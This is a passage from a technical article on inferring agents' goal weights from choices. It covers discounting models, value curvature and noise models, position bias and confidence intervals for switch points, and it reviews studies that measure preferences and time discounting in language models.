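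In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi (2009) also varied the amounts, offering one reward against two, one against three, and two against three. In both species, the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts, whereas exponential discounting predicts a slope of 1 whatever the amounts. The intercepts suggested that delayed rewards lose their value four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

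The slope gives a ratio of values, which may differ from the ratio of amounts. Bezzina, Body and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of disconnecting the orbital prefrontal cortex from the nucleus accumbens core*, let rats choose between 50 microlitres of sugar solution after 0.5 to 12 seconds and 100 microlitres after a longer delay. The indifference lines had a common slope of 3.16, although the larger drink was only twice the size. Three of the four groups of rats had brain lesions, but the slopes did not differ significantly between groups. If taken literally, the slope means that the rats valued the larger drink more than three times as much as the smaller one. But in the paper's formula for value, doubling an amount can at most double its value, so the slope suggests that this formula, or hyperbolic discounting itself, described the rats only roughly.

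A hyperbolic discounter can also reverse its preference on the way. Suppose the agent with k = 0.1 and a ratio of 1.57 is 10 steps from B and 21 from A, and the two routes share their first eight steps. At the start the agent slightly prefers A, because it would accept a distance of up to 21.4 steps. After eight steps B is 2 steps away and A is 13, but the agent would now accept only 8.9 steps for A, so it turns off to B. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) states the general result that only exponential discounting guarantees that preferences never reverse merely because time passes. An experimenter should therefore count distances from the place where the two routes divide, because the agent commits itself there. Under exponential discounting or a step cost, the shared steps cancel, so the starting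 point of the count doesn't matter.

### Calibrating distance with amounts

Varying the amount of one goal distinguishes exponential discounting from a step cost. Suppose the agent is indifferent between one unit of B at 4 steps and two units of B at 11 steps. Both options serve B, so the comparison measures the effect of distance without involving A.

Under exponential discounting, 2γ^7 = 1, so γ is about 0.906. The original switch point, with A eight steps farther away than B, then gives a ratio of γ^(-8), or about 2.21. Under a step cost, 2w_B - 7c = w_B, so w_B = 7c. w_A is 8c larger, or 15c, so the ratio is 15/7, or about 2.14.

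The two models give different predictions when the agent can get three units of B instead of one. Under exponential discounting, the agent should accept up to 7 × ln 3/ln 2, or about 11.1, extra steps for the three units. Under a fixed penalty per step, it should accept up to 14, because each additional unit offsets another seven steps.

Hyperbolic discounting also predicts 14. Indifference between one unit at 4 steps and two at 11 requires k to be 1/3, which makes the ratio of A to B 15/7, the same as under a step cost. Both models imply that, from any one starting distance, each additional unit offsets the same number of extra steps. The experimenter therefore has to vary both the amounts and the starting distance to distinguish all three models.

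| Model, calibrated with two units of B | Ratio of A to B | Extra steps accepted for three units of B | Distance of A at indifference when B is at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.21 | 11.1 | 18 |
| Step cost | 2.14 | 14 | 18 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.14 | 14 | 24.9 |

The ratios are so close because the calibration covered seven extra steps and the conversion covered eight. The choice of model matters much more when the conversion goes well beyond the calibrated range. If A had matched B from 40 steps farther away, the ratio would have been about 52 under exponential discounting and 6.7 under a step cost.

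An experimenter who can vary the amounts could also place everything at the same distance, which avoids having to model discounting. At equal distances, all three models predict that the agent will choose A over two units of B, but three units of B over A. This is a useful check, but with whole units it shows only that the ratio lies between 2 and 3, while the distance sweep gives a more precise estimate.

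People also discount larger sums less steeply. In data that Killeen reproduces, a promise of $100 in 20 years kept about 20% of its value, while a promise of $100,000 over the same period kept about 40%. A model that multiplies value by a fixed function of delay predicts the same percentage for both. Killeen's model instead subtracts the same amount from both values, which is a smaller share of the larger one, so it can fit both results with one set of parameters.

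### When value is not linear in amount

The calibration assumes that two units of B are worth twice as much as one. If the value of n units is √n, two units are worth 1.41 times as much. The same seven-step result then gives a γ of 0.952 and a ratio of 1.49 instead of 2.21 under exponential discounting. Under a step cost, the ratio falls from 2.14 to 1.47. An experimenter who wrongly assumed linear value would overstate the agent's preference for A under either model.

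Curvature also makes the three-unit test less decisive. With square-root value, the step-cost prediction falls from 14 extra steps to 12.4, while the exponential prediction stays at 11.1. The more sharply value levels off, the closer the predictions become, and they coincide when value is logarithmic. Killeen derives the same convergence in general form. An answer near 11 could therefore come from an exponential discounter or from an agent with a step cost for which extra units add little value.

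A linear function poorly describes how people value money. Killeen cites estimates in which the value of a sum is proportional to its size raised to the power of 0.3 or 0.4, so doubling the sum adds only 23% to 32% to its value. A linear function may also be a poor fit for language models. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models with investment portfolios, and all were risk averse, as they would be if money had diminishing returns for them.

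Economists usually measure curvature separately. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (2008), Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison and colleagues had the same people choose between gambles and between sooner and later payments, then fitted one model to both sets of choices. The gamble choices identify the curvature, which makes it possible to estimate the discount rate from the payment choices. The resulting discount rates were lower than those from earlier studies that had assumed linear value.

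The same method would work in a maze. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a room that always contains one coin and an equally distant room that contains two coins 71% of the time and is otherwise empty. If the agent maximizes expected value, two coins are worth 1/0.71 ≈ 1.41 times as much as one, and the experimenter can use that figure in the calibration. But if the agent also dislikes uncertainty, that dislike would look like curvature in how it values coins.

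Two other methods measure curvature without gambles. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (2012), let people divide a sum between two dates. Someone with linear value would put all the money on whichever date paid better after discounting, so how much people spread it out reveals the curvature. An experimenter can also build a standard sequence, a series of amounts in which each step up adds the same value, with every option at the same distance.

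### Why the training discount factor may not apply

Developers choose a discount factor, often 0.99 or 0.999, before training a reinforcement-learning agent. That number may not be the right one to use in the formula for the ratio. If it were, an agent with γ = 0.999 that is indifferent between A at 12 steps and B at 4 would value A less than 1% more than B.

But this γ is a training setting, and the trained agent may respond to distance quite differently. At γ = 0.999, arriving eight steps late reduces the reward by only 0.8%, which may do little to shape the agent's behaviour. If every training level contained a single object, the agent never had to choose between a near object and a far one, so its choices in the sweep come from whatever it learned for other reasons. For example, an agent that heads for whichever object looks largest will favour near objects because they fill more of its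 view, and its sensitivity to distance would then have no connection with γ.

An agent can discount hyperbolically even when its learning rule discounts exponentially. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) simulated an agent made of many small learners, each discounting exponentially with its own γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent chose each action by combining the learners' votes. They then ran a version of Mazur's test on the whole agent, adjusting one delay until the agent chose two rewards equally often over 300 trials. The slope of the indifference line equalled the ratio of the rewards, as it does under hyperbolic discounting. This happens because the average of γ^d over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + d), a hyperbolic curve with k = 1. An ordinary agent is trained with a single γ, but the simulation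 shows that an agent's choices need not follow the discounting rule inside its learning algorithm.

Skalse and Abate describe bounded planning, in which an agent counts rewards within n steps in full and ignores later ones. Suppose an agent looks 12 steps ahead and prefers A to B. It takes A when A is up to 12 steps away and B when A is farther, whether A is worth 1% more than B or a hundred times more. Moving B from 4 steps away to 10 does not change this switch point, so the indifference line is flat and the weight ratio can't be calculated from it.

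The safest course is to measure the effect of distance in the trained agent, using levels as similar as possible to those in the main sweep. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* describes several failed attempts to predict how animals forage from discount functions fitted to their choices between delayed rewards. The animals usually came closer to maximizing long-term intake when foraging than when making those choices. One proposed explanation is that they underestimate the wait between receiving a reward and making the next choice. Signalling that wait more clearly made them appear to discount less.

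### Risk, difficulty and time limits

A risk of failure can produce the same choices as exponential discounting. If each step carries a probability p of ending the run, the agent reaches an object d steps away with probability (1 - p)^d, so an agent that doesn't discount behaves as if its discount factor were 1 - p. With a 1% risk per step, indifference between A at 12 steps and B at 4 means that this agent values A 1.08 times as much as B. If the agent also discounts by γ per step, its effective factor is γ(1 - p), and a distance sweep measures only this product.

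The risk may come from the agent's own mistakes. Suppose it reaches a lone object in 95% of runs when the object is 4 steps away and in 85% when it is 12 steps away. If the agent has learned to allow for this, object A at 12 steps has to be worth about 1.12 (0.95/0.85) times as much as object B at 4 steps to make up for the extra failures alone. An experimenter can measure these success rates by offering each object by itself, and can test whether the agent responds to them by changing the risk while keeping the distance fixed.

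Path difficulty creates a similar problem when longer routes also have more turns and junctions. An agent that avoids turns will then seem to discount distance. Lengthening some routes with straight corridor and others with turns helps separate the two effects. Waiting is another useful comparison, since a door that stays shut for eight steps adds delay without movement. Grossbard and Mazur (1986) similarly separated effort from delay in pigeons in *A comparison of delays and ratio requirements in self-control choice*. In one phase, the birds had to make a set number of responses to get either a small or a large helping of grain, and in another they only had to wait.

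Time limits affect the agent's choices in two ways. If a run ends after 20 steps, the agent can't collect an object 21 steps away, so its choice reverses at the limit whatever its goal weights are. If the agent can collect many objects before time runs out, each step it spends on one object gives up the reward it could otherwise collect per step. In a maze with more rewards, it gives up more per step and will accept a smaller detour for A, even though its goal weights haven't changed.

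In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) found this kind of effect in people. Twenty participants had 700 time steps to earn as much as they could, repeatedly choosing between 5 yen after a short delay and 20 yen after a longer one. Hyperbolic discounting predicts an indifference line with a slope of 4, the ratio of the rewards, but the average slope was 1.1. Schweighofer and colleagues calculated that a slope of 1 would earn the most money, and concluded that most participants had adopted exponential discounting to suit the task.

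A step cost fits their data equally well, because the experiment used only one pair of rewards and both models predict a slope of 1. It may even describe the task more naturally, since a participant waiting for 20 yen was giving up the chance to start the next trial. If so, a longer pause between trials should make people more patient, because it lowers what they could earn by moving on. Bixter and Luhmann (2013), in *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, used a design suited to testing this. Their task had a fixed duration, and they varied the rewards in one experiment and the pause between trials in another.

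### Delay experiments on language models

Although a language model doesn't travel to reach its rewards, a prompt can offer it one outcome now and another in a year. An exchange rate calculated from such a choice reflects both how much the model values each outcome and how it treats delay. Giving both outcomes the same date avoids this problem. If the dates must differ, the experimenter needs to know how the model discounts delayed outcomes.

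Mazeika and colleagues measured the effect of delay by having models choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum 0.5 to 30 times as large after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent. The reciprocal of that multiple is the fraction of its value that a delayed dollar keeps. For example, if a model treats $4,000 in three years as equal to $1,000 now, a dollar in three years is worth 25 cents now.

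They then compared exponential and hyperbolic curves. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fit the data closely and the exponential one fit poorly. The difference is large at long delays. If $1,000 now is equivalent to $1,600 in a year for a model, the equivalent amount in five years is $4,000 on a hyperbolic curve and about $10,500 on an exponential one. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. This comparison excludes models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

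A fixed cost of waiting would produce the same hyperbolic curve. If a model subtracts $50 for each month of delay and values money linearly, it will treat $1,000 now as equal to $1,050 after one month, $1,600 after twelve and $4,000 after sixty. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 per month would give the same amounts, as would a model that calculated simple interest at 5% a month. Changing the immediate sum would separate a fixed cost from the other two explanations. A hyperbolic discounter would treat $10,000 now as equal to $16,000 in a year, but a model with a fixed monthly cost of $50 would treat it as equal to only $10,600.

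Curvature affects these results in a more limited way. If a model's value for money follows a square root, a delayed sum that has to be four times as large as an immediate one to match it has lost half its value, not three quarters, so the model would be more patient than the curve suggests. But this correction turns one exponential curve into another, so it can't explain why an exponential curve fits GPT-4o poorly.

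The weight a model places on the future depends on k as well as on the shape of its discount curve. Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't establish this. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic discounter values a reward five years away at about 1.6% of its full value, while an exponential discounter with a monthly factor of 0.99 values it at about 55%.

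Estimates of how steeply language models discount delayed rewards differ widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the reverse with a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. The models' k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a reward due in 60 days keeps at least 77% of its value for the models and 56% for people. The two studies used different sums, delays and questions as well as different models, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models are more patient.

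Some models have no stable discount rate to measure. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 always preferred the sooner reward and considered size only when both rewards came at the same time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used smaller sums and estimated how the probability of choosing the later reward varied with the delay and the extra money offered. A discounter should choose the later reward more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows, but most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

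The form of the question also affects how much a model discounts later rewards. In the 2023 experiments, the fitted discount rate was between 1.72 and 1.95 in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and between 1.95 and 2.21 in those that mark it strongly. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged a focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favour the present more and an 8-billion-parameter model favour it less.

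Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, inferred discount factors from a simulated job search, in which models accepted or rejected wage offers, rather than by asking directly about delayed money. The lowest wage a searcher will accept is its indifference point between working now and continuing to look, and a patient searcher holds out for a better offer. The models' job-search decisions were harder to explain with any consistent set of preferences than their choices in simple games about dividing money, and the preferences inferred from them were more fragile.

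An apparent preference about time can also be a failure to reason about it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 barely changed its choices. Of the 30 models tested, only large commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose the six-month option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with an all-or-nothing rule that broke down at longer deadlines. A discount rate fitted to answers like Qwen3-4B's would reflect the prompt's layout more than any trade-off between money and time.

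## Estimating a switch point from noisy choices

To estimate a switch point, an experimenter usually fits a curve to the percentages from a sweep and finds where it crosses 50%.

Take an agent that chooses between one gem and x coins, all equally far away so that distance plays no part. The experimenter runs the choice 20 times at each number of coins from one to nine, then fits a logistic model:

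P(gem) = 1/(1 + e^-(β0 + β1x)).

The sum β0 + β1x is the log-odds of choosing the gem, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing the gem divided by the probability of choosing the coins. An even split has log-odds of zero, so the switch point is where β0 + β1x = 0:

x = -β0/β1.

If the fit gives β0 = 4 and β1 = -0.8, the switch point is 5 coins. This agent takes the gem over 3 coins in 83% of runs, over 5 coins in 50%, and over 7 coins in 17%.

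### Two models of the noise

The logistic curve follows from a random utility model. Let the gem have a fixed value w_G and each coin a fixed value w_C, and add a separate random amount to each option's value on every run. If the random amounts come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with noise scale s, the agent's choices follow the logistic model with

β0 = w_G/s and β1 = -w_C/s.

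The noise scale divides both coefficients, so it cancels from their ratio. The switch point is w_G/w_C, the ratio of the goal weights, if value is linear in the number of coins.

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model with normally distributed noise. If the two random parts have standard deviations σ_G and σ_C, then

P(gem) = Φ((w_G - w_C x)/√(σ_G² + σ_C²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This curve also crosses 50% at w_G/w_C. With noise of matching size, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them seldom matters for a switch point.

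Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own variance, so an agent's valuation of nine coins can be noisier than its valuation of one. These differences in variance don't move the true 50% point, but they make the curve lopsided, so an experimenter who fits a symmetrical curve can misplace the switch point.

The steepness of the curve, by contrast, depends on both the strength of preference and the noise. Doubling the noise in the example gives β0 = 2 and β1 = -0.4. The switch stays at 5 coins, but the agent takes the gem over three coins in only 69% of runs. An agent that values a gem at 4 and a coin at 0.8, with a noise scale of 1, has the same choice probabilities as one that values them at 40 and 8 with a noise scale of 10.

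Both models also assume that the agent's valuations vary around a single fixed value. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presented every pair of items to each language model in four wordings and both orders, and found that several underlying rankings predict the answers better than one. In a sweep, an agent that values a gem at 3.5 coins in half its runs and at 7.5 in the other half would split evenly at four, five, six and seven coins. A fitted curve would put the switch at about 5.5 coins, which matches neither value.

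### Position bias and fixed habits

Unlike the noise scale, which cancels, position bias moves the switch point, because it changes β0 but not β1. Suppose a language model reads the two options in a prompt, and coming first adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds. With the gem first, the log-odds of choosing it are 4.8 - 0.8x, and the switch is at 6 coins. With the gem second, they are 3.2 - 0.8x, and the switch is at 4. For a noisier model with a slope of -0.4, the same bias would put the switch at 7 coins with the gem first and 3 with the gem second.

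If the gem always comes first, more runs can't separate the bias from the gem's value, since both contribute only to β0. Asking in both orders separates them. Averaging the two sets of percentages puts the switch point back at 5 coins, although the averaged curve is slightly flatter than an unbiased model's.

An experimenter doesn't strictly need to swap every pair. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of answers, gives a general condition for separating the order effect from the scores. Roughly, the condition is that no set of scores could produce the same effect. For example, an experimenter could put a gem before a coin, a coin before a key, and a key before a gem. If the bias is the same in all three comparisons, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the bias.

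An agent can also have a habit of choosing a particular option, whatever its position. If it takes the gem in 20% of runs regardless of the offer, and otherwise follows the original curve, then P(gem) = 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the original probability. This equals 50% when p is 37.5%, which moves the switch point from 5 coins to about 5.6. Changing the order doesn't remove this error. The experimenter can detect it by offering so many coins that the agent should always take them, because the share of gem choices will then level off at 20% instead of falling to zero. A habit of taking the *first* option in 20% of runs is less harmful, since averaging over both orders returns the switch point to 5 coins.

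A model that always answers "A" is the extreme case of position bias. It takes the gem in every run when the gem is "A" and in none when the gem is "B", so averaged over both orders it takes the gem 50% of the time, however many coins are offered. This average alone makes the model look indifferent, so an experimenter should also report how often position decided the choice.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%, in 27 runs where language models picked between pairs of texts. GPT-3.5 took the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. A correction for position estimated in one session may therefore be wrong in the next.

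Researchers can also include position in the choice model. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) had a language model choose between ways of running a simulated emergency department, each described by two outcomes. The ratio of the two fitted coefficients gives the relative weight of the outcomes, as in the coin example. The study also compares the choice model's predictions with those of a benchmark that uses only presentation order. This check is useful because the weights mean little if order predicts the choices just as well.

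### How precisely a sweep locates the switch

The switch point is a ratio of two estimates, so its uncertainty depends on both. The delta method approximates it by treating the ratio as a straight line near the estimate x*:

Var(x*) ≈ [Var(β0) + 2x* Cov(β0, β1) + x*² Var(β1)]/β1².

With 20 runs at each of nine settings, the original agent's estimated switch point has a standard error of about 0.26 coins and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 5.5 coins.

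The approximation is unreliable when the slope is weak. Suppose the fitted slope is -0.2, the switch is again at 5 coins, and there are five runs at each setting. The delta method gives an interval of 2 to 8 coins. But the slope's standard error is 0.12, so the data are compatible with a slope of zero, which would mean the agent chose at random and had no switch point.

Fieller's method handles this case correctly. For each possible number of coins, it checks whether the data rule out an even split, and the interval contains every number they don't rule out. For the original agent, the interval is almost the same as the delta method's. For the weak slope, it includes every number of coins. With eight runs per setting and the same fitted curve, the interval becomes finite but still stretches from below zero to about 12 coins.

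A Fieller interval can consist of two separate ranges. For example, an agent that takes the gem in about 80% of runs at every setting clearly doesn't switch within the tested range, but it might switch at a much larger number of coins. Because the sign of the slope is uncertain, the interval also includes values far below the tested range.

Very consistent choices cause the opposite problem. If the agent always takes the gem over four coins or fewer and always takes five coins or more over the gem, the data are perfectly separated. The likelihood keeps rising as the slope gets steeper, so there is no best estimate, and any switch point between four and five coins fits equally well. Software may stop at a huge coefficient and report a huge standard error. The experimenter should report the range from four to five coins, or test amounts inside it if the good is divisible. Even unanimous choices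 leave some doubt about the probabilities, since 20 gems in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

Runs near the switch point give the most information about its location, because each run contributes information in proportion to p(1 - p), where p is the probability of choosing the gem. That product is 0.25 at five coins but only 0.04 at one coin, where the agent almost always takes the gem. Moving all 180 runs to four, five and six coins would cut the standard error of the switch point from 0.26 to 0.20. But it would also nearly double the standard error of the slope and hide any habit that appears only at extreme offers.

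For this reason, Buchanan and Foster recommend two rounds, a broad one to learn the rough shape of the curve and a second concentrated near the estimated indifference point. Mazeika and colleagues choose which outcomes to compare in a similar way. After an initial random set of comparisons, they favour pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.

More runs of the same prompt reduce only sampling noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replicated political science studies with a language model. Repeating 493 identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, but reversing the order of the options changed the answer in nearly 9% of pairs. A confidence interval computed from repeats of one prompt would miss the variation caused by option order.

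### When the noise model misorders preferences

Some random utility models have a flaw that more data can't fix. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with 10% probability and $1 otherwise. A more risk-averse person should be less likely to take the gamble. But under a standard utility formula with logistic noise, the predicted probability of gambling falls only until the risk-aversion parameter reaches 0.75, then rises.

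This happens because the noise scale is fixed. At high risk aversion, the formula gives both options very similar utilities, even though the person clearly prefers the sure $5. The noise is then large relative to the difference in utility, which pushes the prediction towards 50%. As a result, the model predicts that a person with a risk aversion of about 0.32 and a person with a risk aversion of 2 will both gamble about 33% of the time.

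This problem affects real estimates. Using choices by 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with a random parameter model, which adds noise to the person's risk aversion instead of to each option's utility. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The two models gave almost identical estimates of impatience, 0.27 and 0.26, because the problem affects impatience estimates mainly when payments are very distant.

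In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept the criticism but argue that it may have gone too far, since it isn't clear that every choice probability should fall as risk aversion rises. They construct random utility models that satisfy a weaker requirement and show that some models already in use also satisfy it.

A sweep largely avoids the problem, which comes from inferring a preference from how far a choice percentage is from 50%. The experimenter varies the sure payment until the person chooses each option half the time. At that payment the two options have equal utility, whatever the noise scale. More risk-averse people will switch at smaller sure payments, so the switch point orders people correctly by risk aversion.

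### Reading utilities from a model's logits

For open language models, researchers can bypass sampling noise. A model converts its logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. When only the answers "A" and "B" are possible, softmax reduces to

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(-(u_A - u_B)/τ)),

where u_A and u_B are the two logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the logistic random utility model, with the logits as fixed values and the temperature as the noise scale. The gap between the logits can therefore be read directly as a difference in utility, and it is zero at the switch point.

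For any single prompt, this equivalence is a mathematical identity, so it isn't evidence that the model has preferences. A more meaningful test is whether one utility formula can explain the gaps across hundreds of prompts. Buchanan and Foster ran this test in June 2026 on twelve models that answered with a single letter and no prior reasoning. Seven were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

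The options came from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. For the open models, the estimates used 680 pairs, each in both orders, in which neither portfolio was better on both return and risk. The regression was

u_A - u_B = α + θ1Δμ + θ2ΔR,

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in average squared return and α is the position bias. Taking half the difference between a pair's logit gaps in the two orders removes α. The steepness κ is θ1, and the weight on risk, β, is -θ2/θ1. (This β is separate from the β0 and β1 of the coin example.) For the commercial models, which didn't expose the necessary logits, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in each order and fitted a logistic model.

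They first ran six tests of consistency, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all its probability on the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
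| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The weight on risk varied by a factor of nearly four across the models.

| Model | Reflexivity | Independence | Steepness κ | Weight on risk β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
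| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
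| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The weight on risk and the steepness of the response together determine how a model chooses. The fitted values imply that Gemma 4 would choose a portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation over one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation more than 99.9% of the time. Ministral 3 would do so only about 55% of the time, because it puts more weight on risk and its response is much less steep.

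Steepness also affects the independence scores, so comparing them between models is misleading. The worse third option changes the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4, which scores 0.122, and by a factor of only 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 0.920. Llama 3.1 8B scores better largely because all its preferences are weak on the logit scale. Dividing each change in log-odds by the model's steepness converts it into expected return. The third option then shifts Gemma 4's comparison by roughly 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama 3.1 8B's by roughly 4.2, so Llama 3.1 8B is the less stable of the two for estimating an exchange rate.

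Buchanan and Foster then checked the estimator on models with known preferences. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility formula, with β set to 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On new portfolio pairs, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but given its standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The gaps are small in practical terms, at 13% and about 1%, but they suggest that the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the error in a regression on logits comes from the imperfect formula and not from sampling.

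Changes in wording had a much greater effect. When the researchers replaced the full sentences with a compact list of the same figures, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, and Ministral 3's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's barely changed. Asking for reasoning before the answer nearly halved β in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. It also increased the size of the position bias in all four models tested. A β estimated from one prompt may therefore reflect that prompt more than the model, even if its standard error is small.

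### Instability near indifference

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability is visible only near indifference. This follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose a change of wording lowers the log-odds of choosing one option by 1. If the log-odds started at 7, the probability of choosing that option falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, which nobody would notice. If the log-odds started at 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, and the majority choice reverses. In the coin example, the same change would move the switch point by 1.25 coins.

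Position bias shows the same pattern. For the seven open models, the researchers counted how often a model chose the same letter in both orders, which meant that position decided the outcome. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those where the utility formula scored the two portfolios equally.

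Experimenters estimate a switch point from choices near indifference. Perfect monotonicity scores and near-perfect transitivity scores therefore only weakly support an exchange rate, because most of the comparisons behind them are far from indifference. A better test is to repeat the whole sweep with different wordings, orders and added options, then report how far the switch point moves.

The equal-utility comparisons also count against relying on the formula alone. If the formula were exact, the position-corrected log-odds would be zero in all of them. On average they were 1.8 away from zero, which corresponds to a split of 86% to 14%. A fitted indifference curve can pass through points where the model has a clear preference, so a direct sweep is a useful check on a calculated exchange rate.

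### Whether order effects express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's choice of the same letter in both orders as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" both times. In low-confidence choices, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers also found that these order effects become rarer in larger models.

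Alternatively, an option's position may have a value of its own, which an experimenter could estimate alongside the values of the outcomes and express in dollars. GPT-4o's answers fit this view equally well. It switches somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money comes first, and somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000 when the money comes second. An ordinary position bias produces the same pattern, as in the coin example, where the switches are at 6 and 4.

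Mazeika and colleagues reply that order effects don't show that a model lacks meaningful preferences, and point out that averaging over both orders improves their predictions. They also use this averaging for their exchange rates between human lives. But averaging would cancel an ordinary bias too, so the improvement doesn't show whether the order effects come from such a bias.

The identical portfolios provide a sharper test. Qwen3 14B had an average position bias of 1.38 in log-odds. If that bias were constant, the model would score about 0.40 for reflexivity, but it scored 0.001 because it gave almost all its probability to one letter. With a constant bias, Gemma 4 would score about 0.72, but it scored 0.000. Position has a much stronger effect in these two models when the options are exactly equal, as the indifference explanation predicts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, close to the 0.91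 that a constant bias would give, so it shows little sign of responding differently to ties.

Other results make a fixed convention for indifference less likely. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B favoured the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and the second on another. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in another, although reversing the order changed its answers about equally often in both.

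The two explanations lead to different exchange rates. If "A" in both orders means indifference, GPT-4o treats a car as equal to any sum within a band around $3,000. If it reflects a bias, there is a single indifference point somewhere in that band. With an open model, an experimenter could test the explanations by raising the sum in small steps and averaging the log-odds of choosing the money over both orders. The average would stay near zero across the band if the model were indifferent there, but would rise steadily and cross zero once if the model had a constant bias.

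## When goal weights can be identified

More runs give a more precise estimate of a switch point, but even a precise estimate could still fit many goal weights. A weight is identifiable if, with unlimited data, only one value would fit the agent's observable choices, given the stated assumptions about its goals, its discounting and how it turns goals into actions.

### Known goals and a linear value

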